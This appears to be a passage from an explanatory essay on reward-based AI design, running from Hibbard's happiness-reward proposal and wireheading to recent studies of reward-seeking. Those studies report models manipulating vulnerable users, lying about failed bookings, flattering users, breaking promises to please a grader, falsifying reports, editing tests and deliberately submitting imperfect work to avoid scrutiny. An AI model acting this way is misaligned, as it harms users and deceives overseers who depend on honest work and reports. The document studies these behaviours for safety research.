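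In September 2012 Hibbard publicly withdrew his proposal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He explained that the column was mainly about the politics of safe AI but also informally described a technical solution, which he repeated and tidied up in 2004 and 2008. The 2008 version required any mind that wanted much more than normal human intelligence to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. A machine would learn to recognise that satisfaction in people. Hibbard now wrote that such a machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a specific case of the general problem Hutter and Dewey had described, and said that his new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, superseded the old idea.

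Hibbard still considered the claim about smiling faces mistaken, but said that his admission of the "true error" made the argument moot.

An invented example shows how the error works. Suppose that helping people gives a machine a signal of 0.8, because even well-treated people have some complaints, and that altering their brains so that they are content with anything gives 1.0. A machine that maximises the signal will alter their brains. Now suppose instead that people as they are today rate both outcomes.

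| What the machine does | Signal it later receives | Rating by people as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alters people | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The altered people really are content, so the machine correctly recognises them as satisfied. A better recogniser of happiness would therefore not help. The relearning that Hibbard added in 2004, in which the machine would check its idea of happiness with people, would not help either, because the altered people would agree with it.

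Giving future rewards more weight can make the machine more likely to alter people. Suppose it needs ten steps to alter everyone, with no reward during those steps and a reward of 1.0 at every step afterwards. It will do this if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.8, which means a discount factor above about 0.978. At γ = 0.95 it helps people, and at γ = 0.99 it alters them. Hibbard had relied on machines giving weight to long-term rewards to stop them from drugging people. That works when the pleasure is brief and the damage lasts, but it favours altering people when their contentment lasts.

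The error Hibbard admitted goes beyond Yudkowsky's objection about smiling faces, because it remains even if the machine recognises life satisfaction perfectly. His critics had come close to identifying it. Yudkowsky had warned that the machine might rewire its programmers, and Powell that it might leave people's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard had answered Powell by appealing to what most people would call satisfaction, but had not considered what would happen if the machine changed most people.

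The usual categories don't quite fit this error. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the measurement of its reward, from other reward hacking, in which the measurement works but doesn't capture what the designer wanted. Designers can prevent other reward hacking with a better reward, but to prevent wireheading they have to keep the agent from controlling its reward signal. When the reward is human happiness, the machine measures people, who are also part of the measuring instrument. Because the machine is supposed to help people, a designer can't lock them away from it as Lenat locked away a circuit.

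### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard first addressed Ring and Orseau's problem. He proposed that a machine should learn a model of the world and then compute its utility, the score it tries to maximise, from that model. He took the idea from his feelings about his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from this mental model that they were reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs themselves, he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

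Hibbard tested this on a tiny artificial world with, in effect, three switches that change in an almost regular sequence. The machine can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also replace its observations with any others, and this ability is a simple delusion box. It leaves its observations alone because doing so lets it guess correctly 99% of the time. If it replaced them, it would lose track of the sequence and be right only half the time.

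Hibbard's two examples show that the idea can work, but he acknowledged that they are not a general proof. He also noted that the machine keeps observing only because the world is partly random. In a fully predictable world, it could stop observing once it had learned the model. The designer has to describe what matters before knowing how the machine's model will represent it. Hibbard's example was a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which works only if the machine's model contains something that matches "John Smith" and "healthy".

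A utility function based on a model stops the machine from fooling itself about people, but it doesn't stop it from altering them, since an accurate model would report that the altered people are satisfied. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds the second part of the repair, building on his 2012 papers. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that takes no action itself observes people and learns a model of the world, including the people in it. Separate programs that each talk to only one person do the communicating.
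2. Another machine uses this model to predict what its possible actions would lead to.
3. It lets a simulated copy of each present-day person explore a predicted future and rate it from 0 to 1.
4. It combines the ratings, with extra weight for improvements to low ones, and chooses its actions accordingly.

In the invented example, the simulated people rate being altered at 0.1, so the machine helps them instead. The machine also counts only people alive now, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Because the simulated people react to particular futures, nobody has to write down a general list of human values, which Hibbard thought people could not do accurately.

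The repair creates a difficulty because people's values change. Hibbard asked whether anyone would want the present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concluded that the machine must regularly relearn what people value. But a machine that maximises its present utility has a reason to resist this, just as the tea-making machine had a reason to delete its reward system. Hibbard had proved in 2011 that, under the usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. That is reassuring if the utility function is right, but it also means that such a machine would not choose to update its utility function when people's values change.

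Hibbard saw the conflict and proposed "self-modelling" agents, which learn to predict their own future judgements, taking the updates into account. He thought it was difficult to prove such a machine safe and did not claim to have done so. He suggested estimating the probability of failure and minimising it. Updates also permit a slow drift, in which a machine makes many small changes to people, each acceptable at the time, and could eventually produce people whom the first generation would have rated at 0.1.

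Critics also questioned whether utility functions based on a model prevent self-delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple counterexample. The state of the world includes the machine's own sensors, so a designer could define utility as the reward the sensors report. According to its model, the machine would then maximise utility by making the sensors always report 1. Hibbard replied privately that his functions were different in spirit. The functions in his examples do differ, because they score something outside the sensors, but the protection then comes from choosing a suitable function, not from using a model alone.

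Yampolskiy expected machines that value states of the real world to be more resilient, but concluded in 2014 that wireheading remained unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines. One danger the survey mentions is that a machine may revise its basic picture of the world and find that its utility function no longer refers to anything in it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, responds to worries about bad models by saying that such models would cause much simpler failures first. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. But a machine could recognise pistols reliably and still be slightly wrong about what people value, and no comparable accident would reveal that error.

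### What Hibbard had meant by reinforcement learning

In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Hibbard said he had used "reinforcement learning" informally for any agent that maximises a discounted sum of future utilities. Textbooks limit the term to agents whose rewards come from the environment, and he tried to follow that usage in his mathematical papers. But Hibbard thought this restriction did not describe real agents well, and that utility functions without it could avoid the problems Dewey, Ring and Orseau had found.

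The broader meaning makes some of Hibbard's early statements easier to defend, but not his 2001 design. In that design, a recogniser inside the machine would have scored faces, voices and body language, so the score would have depended on what the machine observed. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also computes its score internally from its observations, and it too uses the delusion box.

The change also brought Hibbard closer to Yudkowsky. Hibbard's new agent is a planner whose goals do not come from reward, the kind Yudkowsky had described in 2002. It first learns about the world under a temporary training goal, then switches to a utility function that its designer specified at the start. The designer still chooses the machine's motives, as Hibbard had always argued, but not by rewarding its behaviour. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise sets reward maximisers aside and predicts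 that advanced machines will have utility functions that assign value to states of affairs.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to more general utility functions and shows that for some of them no plan is best. For example, an agent might get a utility of 1 − 1/t for pressing a button at step t, and be able to press it only once. Waiting one more step always yields slightly more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The extension works if the utility function is continuous, which rules out cases like this.

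### Whether one number is enough

Hibbard's utility function still gives each possible future a single number. In 2001 he had warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, but he later argued that a machine needs a utility function to make decisions. A machine can't choose between two outcomes if it can't compare them, or among three if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any preferences without these faults can be represented by a utility function. When outcomes are uncertain, preferences must meet two further conditions. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third must not reverse the preference between them (independence), and no outcome may be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity).

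The scores have no fixed scale, so 8 and 10 represent the same preference as 0.8 and 1.0. The scale makes no difference for one person, but it matters when a machine adds up many people's scores, because someone who used larger numbers would count for more. Hibbard admitted that there was no rigorous basis for adding different people's scores, and he limited everyone to scores between 0 and 1 on the principle of one person, one vote.

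A reinforcement learner's goal has to take the form of rewards for separate moments, so a score for each complete future is not enough. The reward hypothesis is that any goal can take this form. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews what researchers have proved about it.

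In 2021 Abel and colleagues proved that in any finite world there is some way of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward based only on the current situation can express. An invented example shows why. A machine gives a patient medicine A or medicine B every morning and every evening. Either medicine works, but mixing them is harmful, so AA and BB are acceptable routines while AB and BA are not. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each medicine in the morning and one for each in the evening. The totals for AA and BB together include each number once, as do the totals for AB and BA. The two sums are therefore equal, so AA and BB can't both score higher than AB and BA. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks both evening numbers by the same factor.

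The designer can solve this problem by making the evening reward depend on what the patient took that morning. Many human concerns also depend on the past. Whether a man should tend his dead brother's garden depends on what he promised years ago, which the garden's present state doesn't show.

Michael Bowling and colleagues found in 2023 that, for agents that can take their whole history into account, a reward can express a preference if and only if the preference meets the four conditions for a utility function and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth requires that delaying two outcomes by one step shrinks the difference between them by a discount factor, which may vary from step to step. Abel and Ho also describe work from 2025 on goals such as keeping a total within a certain range, which an agent can pursue if it tracks the total so far.

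Some reasonable goals fall outside the boundary. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points to goals that require an average to meet a minimum standard. Suppose a machine should make people as happy as possible while keeping the expected risk of a death at or below 1%. A bold plan brings 10 units of happiness with a 2% risk, and a cautious plan brings 5 with no risk. The machine must prefer the cautious plan because the bold one breaks the limit. But if it tosses a coin to choose between them, it can expect 7.5 units with a 1% risk, which the limit allows. It should therefore prefer the coin toss to the cautious plan, even though it prefers the cautious plan to the bold one.

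No agent that maximises an expected score can prefer the cautious plan to the bold one and also prefer a coin toss between them to the cautious plan. If the bold plan scores lower than the cautious one, the coin toss does too. A penalty for deaths doesn't help, because any penalty small enough to make the coin toss score higher than the cautious plan also makes the bold plan score higher than the cautious plan.

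The same paper reports a proof by Miura (2022) that several rewards together can express more goals than one can. It also cites evidence that individual dopamine cells signal errors about different features of an event, rather than all signalling the same number. In this respect, Hibbard's 2004 model was closer to brains than his later utility functions were.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory of goals with strict priorities, in which no gain on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one. Asimov's laws have this form, since a robot may never trade a person's safety for its own. A strict ban on altering people would also have this form. With a single reward, a designer can only penalise altering people by a finite amount, and a large enough benefit will then justify a small enough chance of doing it.

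## Whether trained machines adopt the goal behind their reward

AIXI maximises reward because its inventor defined it that way. Nobody can set a trained machine's goal so directly. Training adjusts the machine until its behaviour earns reward, but people still have to find out what goal it is pursuing. That goal might be what the designer wanted, something that coincided with it during training, or the reward itself. A machine can behave identically during training in all three cases, so experimenters have to test it in situations where the three goals lead to different behaviour.

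### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin brings a reward. Software keeps generating new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the trained agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

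The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, so the reward was not at fault. The agent had learned a different goal that fitted the same rewards, which is called goal misgeneralisation. This failure is more worrying than ordinary incompetence because the agent keeps its skills and can use them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident, so a success rate alone can be misleading. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept running past it.

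Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agents, one that chose the moves and one that predicted the expected return, much like V(s) in Sutton's rule. The prediction was highest at the end of the level, with no noticeable difference whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the prediction peaked just before the wall. Rewarding the agent for coins had trained one part to predict high return at the wall and the other just to move right.

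Another of their games bears on Hibbard's claim that derived values stay subordinate to innate ones. The agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test, with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it gave up on the chests and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. It had come to value keys because they led to chests, and it kept valuing them even when extra keys no longer helped it open any.

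In Hibbard's defence, these agents had stopped learning by the time the researchers changed the game. An agent that kept learning would have lost reward by running past coins and might have corrected itself. Such correction works if mistakes do little harm and the agent keeps receiving rewards.

More varied training also helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the agent looks for cheese, the agent kept using the cheese's usual corner as a guide until the cheese was moved around within quite a large area near it.

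To use this remedy on a machine rewarded for human happiness, designers would have to know what usually accompanies happiness and provide enough cases where one occurs without the other. The medical machine from the earlier example would need cases in which patients hear good news and then get worse, and its reward would have to reflect what happened to them afterwards.

### Rewarding a model for pleased users

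Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to Hibbard's proposal, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then ran the next round with the new version.

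| Situation | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
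| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also developed in Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters compared with Llama's 8 billion.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. To make the personal conversations more realistic, the researchers then let only 2% of the users reward them. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice.

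This kind of harm is hard to find. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a tester who reads 30 at random has about a 55% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Hibbard had warned against rewarding a machine for average happiness because the machine could neglect the people who needed help most. Here, training also favored treating those people worse, because they rewarded the harmful answers.

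The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training into each round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harm, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it taught the model to stop lying about bookings and do something subtler, which was to raise doubts about whether the user should travel, for example because of the weather.

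When the researchers let the model write out private reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But it suggests that a designer can't rely on the model's account of its motives.

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, whereas this model learned to get what the reward measured, which was a poor guide to people's welfare. The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows how training on such users' approval affects a model, but not how many such people exist.

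Hibbard could also object that the users gave their ratings after only one or two exchanges, whereas he wanted machines to value long-term life satisfaction. Someone whose plane ticket doesn't exist will be unhappy at the airport, and a machine that valued long-term satisfaction would take that into account. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. They therefore didn't test the kind of machine Hibbard had in mind.

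They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users because the model usually has no information about the particular rater. Hibbard's machine would have detailed personal information about billions of people. It would need that information to serve each of them well, but could also use it to identify who was easiest to please by the wrong means.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

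OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, based on such things as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of user approval can't be isolated.

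An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 1.0 for approval. Each answer's overall reward is a weighted average of its quality and approval scores.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
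| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The users like the same things in every row, but training favours honesty in the first and flattery in the last.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none tested for sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company went with the users' ratings, which can't easily expose a model that has learned to win approval through flattery, and later called this the wrong decision.

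In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Hibbard would have recognised this as a badly chosen discount rate. Human oversight also worked to some extent, because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and restored the old version. It could do so because it controlled the model, which was then part of a service with 500 million weekly users, according to the company.

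### Turner's argument

These cases don't settle whether a trained machine wants the reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it generally would not. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a machine by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded behaviour.

Turner gives the example of a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see everyone. If the person was not thinking about reward, the pizza does not strengthen thoughts about reward. A person who went out thinking "this will be so rewarding" might gradually come to care about reward, but that is only one possible outcome.

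Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot comes to care about putting rubbish away. Later it learns that the button causes changes in its mind, and it considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would train it to press the button instead of tidying up, so the robot, which cares about tidying, leaves the button alone. The tea-making machine reasoned the same way when it judged its reward system by the cups of tea it would make.

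Turner disputes the objection that selecting machines that get a lot of reward should produce machines that want reward, arguing that evolution did not make people want to spread their genes. If a robot gets its reward only for reaching a red object, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects as for wanting reward.

If Turner is right, Hibbard may have been too quick to apply the results about AIXI to his own proposal. A machine trained on human happiness might come to care about people as they are, and so not want to alter them even if that would raise its reward. Hibbard's comparison with a baby and its mother relies on much the same process. But Turner's argument also undermines Hibbard's larger claim that whoever chooses the reward chooses the motives. On Turner's account, a designer has to work out what each reward will strengthen in a particular machine, and the CoinRun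 agents show how easily a designer can get this wrong.

Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning in a learned model of the world, but thought the main lessons would apply to other methods too. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Reward seems likely to be the target for Hibbard's machine, since the machine would predict future rewards and plan to increase them.

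Language models learn about rewards and AI training from text before their own reinforcement begins, so they can already produce reasoning about reward for training to strengthen. Turner had not analysed this further difficulty in 2022. Turner has since accepted the point and considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement to turn a model into a pure reward maximiser.

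### Why training might favour reward-seekers

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could each earn a machine the highest possible reward, so the reward alone can't show which one the machine has. The machine might want reward or something closely tied to it. It might have a different long-term goal and seek reward during training so that it has influence later. Or it might have a mix of narrower aims and habits that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

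If a reward is flawed, a machine with the motive its designer wanted may not earn the maximum score. Suppose a programming exercise has 100 automatic tests, three of which contain mistakes. A machine that wants to write correct programs passes 97, while one that wants to pass the tests can pass all 100, so training strengthens the second motive more. Similarly, if a measure of happiness sometimes scores flattery above honesty, training on that measure selects to some extent against the kind of machine the designers wanted.

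Mallen's follow-up, *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026), adds a reason to expect training to produce machines that want reward rather than machines with a patchwork of narrow habits. Wanting reward is a single, simple goal that applies in every task, so training strengthens it repeatedly, whereas a narrow habit is strengthened only in the tasks where it is useful. Mallen still considers it far from certain that such machines will arise.

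### Testing for reward-seeking

The strongest evidence so far comes from a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers in training. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader likes would not work well, because it might recognise a test. They changed its beliefs by further training instead:

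1. They generated thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one way of writing a program and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a particular style.

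If the copies tend to follow the grader in both versions, the difference in their behaviour shows how strongly the model favours the grader. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The second authority is necessary because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users shared it.

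The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It mostly identified that authority, though it did less well with a model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run for capabilities, without safety training. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

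Most of these preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped.

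| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late version. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second in the early version, and about 68 times as high in the late version. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

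These results count against a simple reading of Turner's argument, since a preference for single quotation marks has nothing to do with doing the task well. They don't show that the model would seize control of its reward, or that it values the grader's approval for its own sake. The method can't distinguish this from a model that might seek approval as a means to something else. The study also covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The rise was weaker or uncertain in some tasks, and the released o3 may behave differently from versions without safety training.

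Other evidence in the study suggests that the tendency is not unique to o3. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the test files. On one comparison of programming styles, this training raised the average preference for the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. They also describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. In another case, a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted imperfect work, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

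Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which found that training on overt reward hacking made a model misbehave more in situations unlike its training. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to openly permit or request the unwanted behaviour. A model that edits a test with permission is not disobeying anyone, so rewarding the edit is less likely to teach it to seek reward against people's wishes.

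Højmark and colleagues report that models can still generalise in undesirable ways after the remedy is applied. In a separate study of the technique, Anthropic found that effective prompts can be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. If a few words of instruction can change what a model learns from the same reward, the reward alone can't determine its motives.

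### Knowing what people want

Hibbard was right that machines would learn to recognise a lot about people. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment could identify dependent users from their background notes, and other models recognised the openly harmful answers. Approval is also a useful reward much of the time. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models. Those signals include people's judgements, which have therefore helped make ChatGPT more useful.

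The late version of o3 shows why a machine needs more than the ability to tell a happy person from a smiley face. In one transcript that the researchers selected, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded breaking a commitment as a failure, whether or not the task got done. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and that an honest refusal would fail them, so it made the promise and broke it. It knew what its developers wanted, but it decided what to do based on what it knew about the grader.

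What a model has learned about the user affects its reinforcement only through the answers it gives and the rewards they earn. Suppose a model has learned that an honest answer would help someone more, but the honest answer earns a reward of 0.6 and a flattering one earns 1. Over many attempts, training makes flattery more likely. Training need not erase what the model has learned about helping the person, and a model that has learned more about them can flatter them more effectively.

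To make a machine act on its knowledge of people's interests, designers have to reward it for doing so when the answer that helps people differs from the one that pleases them. They could have a copy of the model judge whether each answer served the user. But the judge in Williams and colleagues' booking task was also a language model, and it let through the answers that talked people out of their trips.
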